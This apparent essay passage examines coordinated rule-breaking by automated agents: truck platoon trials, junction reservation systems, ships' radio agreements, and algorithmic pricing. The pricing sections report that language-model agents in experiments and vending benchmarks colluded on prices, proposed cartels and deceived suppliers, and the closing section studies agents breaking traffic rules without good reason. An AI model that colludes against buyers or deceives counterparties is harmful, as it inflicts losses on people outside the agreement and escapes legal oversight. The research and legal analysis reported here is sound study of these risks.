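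The drivers said the purple lights on the trucks made no difference to how often cars cut in. On two-lane roads, they slowed down to let cars pass. That helped people outside the platoon, but the drivers did it on their own initiative, and nothing in the link between the trucks would have prompted it.

In winter, a platoon may have to give up the short gap. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* (2023) reports on 41 trips between Calgary and Edmonton in temperatures from 12°C down to −27°C. The trucks kept three to five seconds apart, more than the two seconds that drivers commonly learn, and still gained some help from the link. On average, they could platoon for about 61 per cent of the time. The following truck used 5.8 per cent less fuel on flat roads but 10.7 per cent more on hills.

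The most informative trial on the safety of outsiders ran on the M5 and M6 motorways in England between 2020 and 2022. Three trucks drove over 12,000 miles, partly as a platoon and partly with ordinary adaptive cruise control for comparison. According to the *HelmUK final report* (2022) from National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, the engineers wanted a gap of 0.5 seconds but settled on 0.8 seconds, or 19 metres at 53 mph, because tests showed that the trucks' brakes varied too much. *Truck platooning UK feasibility study* (2014) had advised using the same type of vehicle to limit differences in braking. All three trucks were the same make, model and year, but that was not enough to make the shorter gap safe.

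The system also estimated each truck's braking from its load. It allowed a gap of 0.8 seconds if the following truck was lighter than the one ahead or no more than half full, but required up to 1.4 seconds if a full truck followed an empty one. The trial put the heaviest truck first, which kept the gaps short. Hauliers whose trucks met by chance on a motorway might not be able to put them in that order.

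A fault in the platooning system could weaken the braking as well as delay it. Normally, the trucks could make coordinated emergency stops at up to 6 m/s². If that function was unavailable, a backup radar could apply the brakes at only 4 m/s². If the truck ahead braked at 6 m/s² and the one behind at 4, the follower would need a gap of about 23 metres at 53 mph to avoid a collision, even if it reacted instantly. The actual gap was 19 metres. The driver could brake harder than the backup system, but would have very little time to do so.

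#### Junctions and motorcycles

The HelmUK team worried most about drivers joining the motorway. A driver at the end of a slip road who meets three closely spaced trucks has to get ahead of them, wait for them all to pass or squeeze in between. The team considered having the trucks widen their gaps briefly at each junction, but the extra space would have been too small. It also considered letting the truck drivers decide whether to open a gap, but concluded that they would usually see a joining vehicle too late to do so safely.

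The team therefore decided in advance where the trucks could stay together. It first calculated how much a joining vehicle would have to slow down at each junction, which narrowed the route's 60 junctions to 15 candidates. After considering visibility, road layout and what traffic officers knew about local driving, it chose six and required the trucks to separate at all the others. This is a strong practical argument for relying on a granted exception rather than judgement on the spot, because at most junctions the vehicles could not have learned what they needed in time to act on it.

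Separating and re-forming eliminated nearly all of the fuel savings. The trucks spent only 53.5 per cent of their driving time in a platoon and used 0.5 per cent less fuel than with ordinary cruise control, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without interruptions, they might have saved 4.1 per cent. In the inequality for judging a deviation by its outcome, the precautions reduced *C*, the burden on outsiders, but also removed most of *B*, the benefit.

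Motorcyclists were a separate problem. In track tests, when a motorcycle moved between two of the trucks, the gap did not widen and the platoon did not disengage. Later tests gave mixed results, so the team made the drivers responsible for watching for motorcycles. Reviewers checked about 4,000 flagged events from the road trial and found no hazardous cut-in by a motorcycle. That is reassuring about the drivers, but driverless trucks would need to detect motorcycles reliably.

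The trucks never followed closer than 0.8 seconds while linked, but sometimes did when their drivers were in control. Earlier research on the M1 found that about 7 per cent of trucks followed within one second of the vehicle ahead. A steady 0.8-second gap breaks the two-second recommendation, but a safety comparison should also consider how people drive. At the six approved junctions, the researchers found no sign that platooning increased the risk to other road users or disrupted traffic.

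National Highways concluded that platooning was at least as safe as adaptive cruise control if someone managed the risk at junctions, but recommended introducing it first without the short gaps. Trucks that warn each other electronically but stay at least 1.4 seconds apart get the safety benefit of earlier braking and leave joining drivers as much room as they have now. An operator whose main concern was safety could do that today without straining the rules on distance any more than cruise control already does.

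All these trials were too small to measure the risk of serious crashes. Even with no crashes in 5,050 miles of platooning, one can be 95 per cent confident only that crashes happen less often than about once every 1,700 miles. The trials also provide little evidence about slower effects, such as drivers copying the short gaps. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), however, simulator participants did not follow a given type of vehicle more closely when more automated trucks were around.

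### Reserving a place at a junction

A platoon uses coordination to shorten a gap. Dresner and Stone's intersection manager uses it to replace traffic lights with reservations. *LIDSA* (2026), which proposes a newer design for junctions without signals, counts theirs among the first of its kind. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. An approaching car tells the manager when it expects to arrive, how fast it will be going, how large it is and where it wants to go.
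2. The manager divides the junction into small squares and works out which ones the car will occupy at each moment.
3. If nobody else has reserved any of those squares for the same moment, the manager reserves them and confirms the booking.
4. If there is a conflict, the manager refuses. The car slows down and asks for a later slot, and must not enter the junction without one.
5. A car with a booking crosses as agreed. If it finds that it will arrive too early or too late, it cancels and asks again.

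In the simplest version, the manager handles requests in the order they arrive. Two cars can pass through the same square half a second apart, which would look reckless to anyone watching but is safe if both keep to their bookings.

That half second is not enough to protect someone who has no booking. A car travelling at 54 km/h covers 7.5 metres in half a second, but it needs about 24 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². If a cyclist rides into a square that the manager treated as empty, a car that was safe from the other cars may be unable to stop in time. As with the platoon, the cars have gained capacity by giving up a margin that protected everyone.

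#### Human drivers

Dresner and Stone also designed a version for mixed traffic. It keeps the lights for human drivers and lets an automated car cross on red if the car can reserve a path that does not conflict with the traffic on green. The intersection manager grants this permission, so the car is using an exception that the system already provides. But a pedestrian who sees the red light cannot see the reservation, so the manager has to protect the crossings as carefully as the lanes on green.

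Human drivers also complicate the reservations. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) addresses streets where most drivers are still human. The manager cannot direct these drivers and does not know which way they will turn or how small a gap they will accept, so it has to predict their movements and plan the automated cars' movements around them.

In *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025), five miniature connected cars first crossed a junction in a priority order set by the infrastructure. The researchers then replaced one with a human-driven car. The infrastructure resumed managing the other four by priority only after that car had crossed.

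If one human driver is enough to interrupt the normal procedure, the benefits of coordination shrink quickly as the share of human drivers grows. Imagine a junction with five cars at a time, each of which may or may not have a human driver:

| Share of cars with human drivers | Chance that at least one of the five has a human driver |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 97% |

This calculation is pessimistic, because a good manager could let some cars go when their paths are well away from the human driver's. It also assumes that human drivers arrive at random. But it shows why a simulation in which every car is automated is a poor guide to a street where nine in ten cars are.

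The system is also most likely to overlook human drivers, whom it can least control. In the miniature test, the cameras sometimes failed to detect a connected car, which did not matter because the car was transmitting its position. A human-driven car sends no such message, so if the cameras miss it, the manager has no other way to detect it.

#### Cyclists and pedestrians

Cyclists could carry a phone that makes reservations, but few people would want to depend on its battery. *Towards Mode-Balanced Intersection Control* (2026) instead uses roadside sensors to measure the position and speed of cyclists, who ride in their own lane. The controller can tell the motor vehicles, which are all automated, when to speed up or slow down, but cyclists receive only advice about how fast to ride.

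The design keeps the junction's traffic lights and adds an amber phase for cyclists, as well as a short all-red period between phases so that anyone still crossing can get clear. Fully connected cars would not need either addition. The design gives up some of the efficiency of reservations so that cyclists have a signal they can see and understand, which seems a fair trade-off wherever people without a link use the same junction.

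Pedestrians face a similar difficulty with platoons on ordinary roads. At 50 km/h, a 15-metre gap between two trucks passes in about 1.1 seconds, while someone walking at a normal pace needs about 2.5 seconds to cross one lane. A person who assumes the first truck is alone and steps out behind it would be in serious danger. *Wait or cross?* (2026) examines how trust, perceived risk and general habits affect the gaps pedestrians accept when an automated truck platoon approaches. The Ohio testers did not want to rely on pedestrians' judgement, so they recommended switching off platooning whenever the trucks encountered them.

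### Ships that agree by radio

Ships' officers have been able to talk by radio for decades, so the shipping industry has long experience of what happens when people arrange a private exception to a traffic rule. The international collision regulations (COLREG) set out how ships should pass each other. For example, two powered ships that meet head-on should both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. A ship may depart from the regulations when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

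Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency discourages ships' officers from calling each other to agree on a manoeuvre. In *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), it warns that using VHF radio to avoid a collision can waste time and may even be dangerous, and that officers may agree on something that breaks the regulations and causes the collision they were trying to prevent. Transport Malta's *The Use of VHF Radio Communication and AIS for Collision Avoidance* warns of the same risks, citing an accident investigation.

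The British guidance describes several collisions. In a case published in 2002, two ships were approaching each other in fog. One called to propose passing "red to red", which means port to port because ships carry a red light on that side. The other accepted, but the caller spoke poor English and had meant "green to green", or starboard to starboard. Neither ship properly checked what the other was doing, and they collided.

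In another case, which drew attention in 2014, a bulk carrier and a container ship collided in open sea with hardly any other traffic. The officers had relied entirely on the radio to negotiate a manoeuvre that went against the regulations. They had not used English, the working language on both ships, so an officer who was taking over the watch on one of them could not understand the plan despite being responsible for carrying it out.

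A case published in 2006 is the most relevant to machines, because language was not the main problem. An officer agreed by radio to pass an approaching ship starboard to starboard, which required a turn that broke the regulations, but the person who answered was on a third ship. Nobody on the approaching ship knew about the agreement. That ship and the officer's turned towards each other, and the crews realised too late to avoid a collision. *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* adds that if the officer had agreed to a manoeuvre that followed the regulations, the ships would have passed safely despite the mistaken identity.

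These are only the cases that went wrong. Nobody has counted the radio agreements that prevented a collision, and the agency accepts that officers may sometimes use them, for instance in waters where ships need a local pilot. CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, also accepts that a radio call may occasionally help. It advises officers to assume the other ship has not acted until they see it act, and it considers agreements that go against the regulations to be the most dangerous.

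Automated vehicles would avoid some of these mistakes because their messages have fixed meanings and a digital signature can identify the sender. But the receiving vehicle must still match the sender to the right object on the road. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) partly solves this problem for ships by broadcasting each ship's identity and position. The agency still discourages negotiation by radio, partly because small boats, fishing vessels and warships may not carry AIS and some of the data is wrong. The Ohio trucks had a similar problem in early tests, when the lead truck's radar and satellite positions did not match.

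The 2006 collision is a reason to ask, of any coordinated deviation, what happens if the other party never received the message. For example, the car stuck behind a slow tractor might cross the double line because an oncoming car has offered to hold back. If the offer actually came from a car further down the road, the nearer car hasn't agreed to anything and will keep coming. The overtaking car then meets it head-on, whereas a car that stayed behind the tractor would only have been delayed.

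## Markets, where the rule forbids the coordination itself

Competition law treats the sharing of plans between rival sellers as the danger, whereas sharing plans on the road removes at least part of the danger that the traffic rule guards against.

Suppose several sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 20 a unit to supply. At price *P*, buyers take *Q* = 100 − *P* units. If the sellers compete, any seller who charges more than 20 loses customers to a slightly cheaper rival, so the price falls to 20 and buyers take 80 units. *Consumer surplus*, the total difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, is then ½ × 80 × 80, or 3,200.

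If the sellers' agents settle on one price *P* together, their joint profit is (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*), which is highest at a price of 60.

| | Competition | Joint pricing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| **Units sold** | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| **Sellers' profit** | 0 | 1,600 | +1,600 |
| **Consumer surplus** | 3,200 | 800 | −2,400 |
| **Total** | 3,200 | 2,400 | −800 |

Buyers lose 2,400. Sellers receive 1,600 of this, and no one gains the other 800, because 40 units that buyers valued above their cost are no longer sold.

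The plan is locally safe, but it fails the outcome-based test once the buyers' losses are counted. The benefit *B* is 1,600 and the burden on outsiders *C* is 2,400, so the plan would fail even if nothing could go wrong with it. A modest price rise to 30 also fails, because the sellers gain 700 and the buyers lose 750.

More reliable coordination helps everyone when two cars mount a kerb together, but it hurts buyers when sellers coordinate prices. Pricing plans usually break down because a seller cuts its price, which is good for buyers.

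### High prices without an agreement

Two sellers who split the market at a price of 60 earn 800 each per round. If one drops its price to 59, it sells all 41 units and earns 1,599. That temptation makes cartels unstable. But if the other seller responds by charging 20 in every later round, the one that cut its price earns nothing more.

Let *n* be the number of sellers and *δ* the weight that a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Ignoring the small cost of undercutting, keeping the high price pays if

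$$\frac{1600/n}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 1600,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Two sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each values the next round's profit at least half as much as this round's. With five sellers, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Each seller must also notice price cuts and expect the others to retaliate.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs could learn on their own to hold prices above the competitive level. The programs used *Q-learning*, a method that tries actions and keeps a running score of how well each one works. They punished price cuts, with the punishment fading over several rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) explain that some economists doubted this would matter in practice, because Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and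 competitors can easily exploit it. Language models are already trained, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they would also keep prices above the competitive level.

### Language models as sellers

In the main experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

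Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.47, which is above cost because the two products differed slightly, so a firm that charged more than its rival still kept some customers. A single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Agents given this set charged about 1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds. The other set emphasized profit instead, and its agents charged more, sometimes above 1.92, and earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When asked, the profit-focused agents also answered that lower prices increase sales, so the reminder added no new information. A business owner could easily choose either wording without suspecting that it would affect prices.

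To test whether fear of retaliation played a part, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The agents also followed each other's price changes. Under the profit-focused instructions, when one firm cut its price by 0.10, the other's next price was on average about 0.01 lower. This response is much milder than the permanent price war in the calculation above, so fear of punishment probably explains only part of the result.

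The problem persists with newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79. Telling GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should in theory weaken collusion by lowering *δ*, but it left prices at 1.69.

The number and variety of sellers seem to matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that three agents instructed to value future profits raised prices 36 per cent above the competitive level, while four raised them 11 per cent and five only 3 per cent. When language-model agents competed with Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level because neither kind could interpret the other's signals. These results are more reassuring for markets with many different sellers than for a street where three shops all rely on the same model.

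*Sticky Collusion* (2026) asked whether changing the agents would restore competition. In a small pilot, agents running on GPT-6-Luna played the pricing game from Fish and colleagues in five separate markets. In three of them, both firms settled into a band that ran from halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices to 20 per cent above the monopoly price. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level. The experimenters then continued the three colluding markets for ten rounds each under different conditions:

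| What the experimenters changed | Rounds in which both firms stayed in the band |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 30 |
| Replaced one firm's agent | 9 of 30 |
| Replaced both agents | 1 of 30 |

Replacing the agents broke up the collusion but did not help buyers. The new agents started near the highest price their instructions mentioned, which was above the monopoly price. Some of the high prices in these experiments may therefore come from agents' starting prices rather than from learned restraint. Buyers overpay either way, but the two causes would need different remedies.

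Agents can also avoid competing on price by dividing the market between them. Firms did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they sold several goods and chose how much of each to produce.

Sellers collude more when they can message each other. In an auction market described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, messaging greatly increased collusion. Pressure from an authority figure also increased it, while regulatory oversight reduced it. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested used a message channel to agree on price floors, although nobody had suggested it. However, some of these markets make collusion too easy. *Sticky Collusion* points out that in one auction design each seller has only one lot to sell per hour, so it gains nothing by undercutting the others and nothing pushes prices back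 down.

### Simulated vending businesses

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share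 of its emails also concerned coordination.

Cartels among models can break down for the same reason as other cartels, which is that a member can gain by undercutting the agreed price. In a game in July 2026 in which every agent paid $1.50 for a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell for less than $2.15. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), it then cut its own price to $2.14. This is the same kind of undercutting as the move from 60 to 59 in the example above.

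The results had changed again by September, when Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models in four Arena games, although all of them deceived their suppliers. Four games is a small sample, since a model that colluded in one game in five would get through four without colluding about 40 per cent of the time. Still, the September models clearly behaved differently from the June ones, so a regulator would have learned little about them by testing the June models.

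### What counts as an agreement

If real companies had owned these agents, American law would probably have treated the vending agents' emails very differently from the silent pricing in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 covers only agreements. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), plaintiffs must show something like a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

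An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal *per se* once proven. The sellers cannot defend it by arguing that their prices were reasonable, because such agreements almost always restrict competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The ban on price-fixing is thus an entrenched rule in Schauer's sense, while courts applying the rule of reason look at outcomes.

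Similar prices do not prove an agreement. In a market with only a few sellers, each can lawfully keep its price high simply because it expects the others to match any cut. Plaintiffs therefore need additional evidence, which courts call *plus factors*, such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs of an actual conspiracy. If two agents merely learn to avoid price cuts, their owners may have agreed to nothing, but the buyers in the worked example would still lose the same 2,400.

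This gap makes sense when people set the prices, because a court can't order a shopkeeper to forget what the shop across the road charges. But a company can change what its pricing agent sees and the instructions it gets, so the law could conceivably require this. The instructions may not work as intended, though. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profits, the agents wrote more often in their notes that they were worried about price wars.

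The Justice Department does not intend to let companies blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official in its antitrust division, as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance." Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Glad has told companies to know what data goes into their pricing tools and where the results go.

European Union law covers somewhat more conduct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to agreements and to *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless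 they distanced themselves from it or rebutted the presumption with other evidence. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. But a firm may still adapt independently to its rivals' prices, so two agents that learned not to undercut each other, only by watching prices, might escape European law as well.

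### Shared pricing software

Most of the court cases so far concern rivals that take price recommendations from the same supplier. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests sued Cendyn, a pricing software company, and several Atlantic City casino-hotels that used its software. They allege that each hotel fed its confidential prices and occupancy into the software, received recommended rates based on all the hotels' data, and accepted those rates 90 per cent of the time. They also allege that the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them.

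That would be strange for a casino-hotel acting alone. In 2019, casinos brought in about 55 per cent of the industry's revenue and rooms about 19 per cent, so an empty room also meant lost gambling income. In July 2026, the Third Circuit found that this supported an inference of collusion and allowed the case to proceed. It decided only that the allegations were plausible, and the guests still have to prove them.

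Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously let such a claim past this stage. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* argues that outcomes increasingly depend on whether plaintiffs allege that the software pools confidential data.

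Evidence about the software can also clear its supplier. Baker McKenzie (2025) describes two cases against Yardi, which makes software for landlords. One court allowed the claim that sharing the algorithm was *per se* illegal. In the other case, a California court ruled for Yardi because the source code showed that customers used the software independently, without sharing sensitive pricing data.

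The best-known dispute concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. The Justice Department sued it in 2024 for using competing landlords' confidential data, and the two sides announced a settlement in November 2025, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms:

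- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned rents between competitors.

A monitor would check compliance for three years, according to PolicyRisk (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that a court has let a group of states continue their own case against RealPage and three landlords.

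Common Dreams quotes a critic who called the settlement a sham, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. The experiments support part of that criticism. Fish and colleagues' agents saw only their competitor's past prices, not its confidential data, and still charged well above the competitive level, so a ban on pooling data would not have stopped them. But such a ban does remove something that makes collusion much easier, and it gives a monitor something definite to check.

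California and New York have gone further by statute. California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026), it forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an anticompetitive agreement. It also forbids distributing one while coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, argue that the first ban covers conduct that was already illegal, and that the main change is to lower what plaintiffs must allege to start a case. They contrast California's general law with New York's, which covers only rented homes.

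Neither statute was written for two shops that each give similar instructions to their own language model. If both shops use the same model, a court might have to decide whether a general-purpose product that also writes their emails counts as a shared algorithm.

### Joint conduct that helps buyers

Competitors may lawfully cooperate in many ways, some of which benefit customers. Suppose the sellers in the worked example share a warehouse, which cuts their unit cost from 20 to 10. If they keep setting prices separately, the price falls from 20 to 10, and consumer surplus rises from 3,200 to 4,050. If they also set prices together, they will charge 55, and consumer surplus will be only about 1,010. Even if sharing the warehouse cut their unit cost to zero, their most profitable joint price would be 50. No saving could therefore make joint pricing good for these buyers, and the sellers can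 share the warehouse without setting prices together.

Prices can also move together for innocent reasons. If the cost of a common ingredient rises from 20 to 30 and every seller's agent raises its price to 30 within the same minute, the prices match but nobody has gained. The gap between price and cost is more informative than when prices change. Better software can also undermine a cartel. The Third Circuit cites research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that more accurate demand forecasts make a firm more tempted to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay a lot.

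The court also took seriously a warning from the International Center for Law & Economics, which had filed a brief supporting the hotels. The center asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The court replied that the hotel guests had alleged much more than that. They claimed that the hotels shared confidential data and that each was confident the others would not undercut it.

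American regulators are rewriting their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Chamber, a business group, has also asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety. One possible answer it offered them, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was that no exemption is needed because existing law can already recognise genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation.

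### What an exception would have to show

Article 101 has an exception that fits this problem well. An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving these gains, and they must not let the firms eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Until 2004, firms that wanted this exemption had to notify the Commission and wait for approval. Firms now judge for themselves whether they qualify, and must prove it if challenged.

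Delivery agents that shared routes so that fewer vans drove half empty might meet all four conditions. Agents that also shared their future prices almost certainly would not, because they could save the same fuel without sharing prices. The condition that the restriction be indispensable therefore helps separate the two cases, whatever the agents intended.

The agents' own statements would not be good evidence in any case. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, and it said no. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. Source code, which settled the question for Yardi, would not settle it here, because the code that runs a language model does not show how the model will respond to a rival's price.

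Tests of behaviour would be more informative, provided they covered the conditions in which agents collude most: few sellers, the same model on every side and an open message channel. Small changes in wording changed prices a lot, so the tests would have to use the instructions firms actually give their agents. Someone would also have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

Even a good simulation leaves out things such as new competitors and disloyal customers, so the authority would also need evidence from real sales. Real prices would be harder to judge than those in the worked example, where the cost is known to be 20 and a price of 60 is clearly too high. Firms know their costs better than the authority does and have a reason to overstate them. The authority could address this by allowing route-sharing in some cities, chosen at random, and comparing what buyers pay there with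 what they pay elsewhere. If prices rose where the agents could talk, the firms would have to explain why sharing routes had made delivery more expensive.

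## Whether AI agents can tell a justified deviation from a convenient one

An agent that is about to break a rule usually has to decide at once whether its reason is good enough, often with nobody to ask. It can err by obeying the rule when that does serious harm, or by breaking it for convenience and calling that necessary.

One possible safeguard is a *legitimacy check*, which lets an agent break a rule only if obeying it would threaten real harm, no lawful action would achieve the same result, and the agent breaks the rule no more than necessary. Two cars that mount an empty kerb to let an ambulance through would probably pass. Two trucks that save fuel by driving closer together than the law allows would fail the first condition.

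### A fire in a simulated town

In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built such a check into language-model agents in a simulated town. They adapted the town from Smallville, the setting of a 2023 experiment with similar agents, and added traffic lights, one-way streets and a fire that the researchers could start and put out. The agents walked the streets before each experiment, so an agent that crossed on red already knew the legal route and how long it would take.

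The name stands for the four steps by which an agent decides:

1. **Perception.** The model turns the scene into a list. It records whether a traffic officer is in view and how far away, what nearby agents are doing, and any hazards or pressures, each with a distance and a severity.
2. **Assessment.** The model gives five scores from 1 to 100. They cover the risk of punishment, the share of nearby agents that are obeying, how strongly others would expect obedience, the benefit of breaking the rule, and the legitimacy of breaking it.
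3. **Verdict.** If legitimacy is below the agent's threshold, the agent must obey, whatever the other scores are. Otherwise it weighs the other four and may still decide to obey.
4. **Emulation.** The agent acts, and breaks only the rule that the verdict covers. Someone fleeing a fire may cross on red but may not take a parked bicycle. Nearby agents see what happened and can take it into account in their next decision.

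With ℓ for the legitimacy score and τ for the threshold, the third step is

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{obey} & \text{if } \ell<\tau\\ \text{weigh the other four scores} & \text{if } \ell\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

The model sets each agent's threshold from a short description of its character. It gave 75 to a retired teacher who respects rules, 40 to a fashion designer who trusts her own judgement, and 65 to Carlos Cooper, a careful scientist. Before the fire, Cooper's legitimacy score for breaking a rule was 8. When the fire was two tiles away on the map, the score was 91, and he fled the wrong way up a one-way street and crossed on red. When the fire was fifteen tiles away, the score had fallen to 42, below his threshold, and he obeyed the rules again.

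Eight of the ten agents were in the café where the fire started, and two were far away. In a separate scenario, two of the ten were fifteen minutes late for a meeting and saw scripted characters jaywalk at a crossing just before reaching it themselves. Yehia and colleagues ran each scenario five times on each of four models from 2024. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the strongest performer. The "ordinary" agents used the same model with the original Smallville software.

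| Share of decisions in which agents... | With the check | Without the check | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| broke a traffic rule to escape the fire | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| broke an unrelated rule during the fire | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| obeyed a traffic officer during the fire | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| jaywalked when late, after seeing others do it | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The ordinary agents made both kinds of mistake. Some queued at a red light while the café burned, yet more than half of the agents' decisions at the crossing were to jaywalk for a meeting. GPT-4o did better in the other columns. The problem was the Smallville software, which rated events by social importance, with things like a break-up near the top. The fire therefore averaged only 29 out of 100, compared with an average severity of about 87 under PAVE. An agent can misjudge a situation because its software plays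 down or leaves out the fact that matters.

Removing the legitimacy check hardly changed how often agents broke a traffic rule to escape the fire. It had the largest effect on violations without a good reason. Jaywalking under peer pressure rose from 0.04 to 0.39, and agents that had a good reason to break one rule became ten times as likely to break others. They also obeyed officers less often, but that change was smaller.

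These results are less impressive than they look, because the instructions for scoring legitimacy include worked examples that almost exactly match the situations in the experiment. One example is a fire two tiles away from someone at a red light, which scores 92. Another is time pressure at a red light, which scores 12, and the instructions add that time pressure never counts as necessity. GPT-4o showed that it could apply a ruling to a case very like the one it had just read about, which is useful but closer to following a granted exception than to judging a new situation.

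The agents' obedience to officers is also hard to interpret. They broke the rules in 5 per cent of decisions within three tiles of an officer and in 65 per cent beyond twelve. In one run, the fashion designer stopped four tiles from an officer as her score for the risk of punishment rose. She had not yet received any instruction, and her legitimacy score was still far above her threshold. Her justification might well have mentioned the officer, as most did, but an agent that stops because it may be caught will behave differently on a road with no police.

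Agents went back to obeying the rules about 40 simulated seconds after they left the area of the fire. The German truck drivers kept their short gap for an average of twelve minutes after uncoupling. This comparison is biased in the agents' favor because the legitimacy score depends only on present hazards, so the memory of an earlier emergency cannot raise it.

#### How often the exception would be real

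Because real emergencies are rare, even a 0.04 rate of needless jaywalking can mean that most violations are unjustified. Suppose an agent is tempted to break a rule on a thousand occasions, and only one is an emergency. At GPT-4o's rates, it would break the rule in the emergency with a probability of 0.81 and on about 40 of the other 999 occasions. About one violation in fifty would then be justified.

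That can still be worth it. An agent that always obeyed would make one mistake, but it could be a fatal one. If failing to escape does *h* times as much harm as a needless jaywalk, discretion does less harm overall when

$$0.81\,h>0.04\times 999,\qquad\text{that is, when } h \text{ is more than about } 49$$

Burning to death is surely more than 49 times as bad as jaywalking on a quiet street. For two trucks 12 metres apart, needless violations could do more harm than justified ones prevent, because a needless violation might itself kill someone. The frequency of emergencies here is invented, and the late commuters had jaywalkers in front of them every time, so the real figures could be better or worse. But Schauer had this sort of count in mind, and it must include the needless violations as well as the impressive success rate in emergencies.

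#### Two agents with one plan

Yehia and colleagues did not test coordinated violation, which they list as a limitation. They also did not test disputed emergencies or conflicting orders from two authorities.

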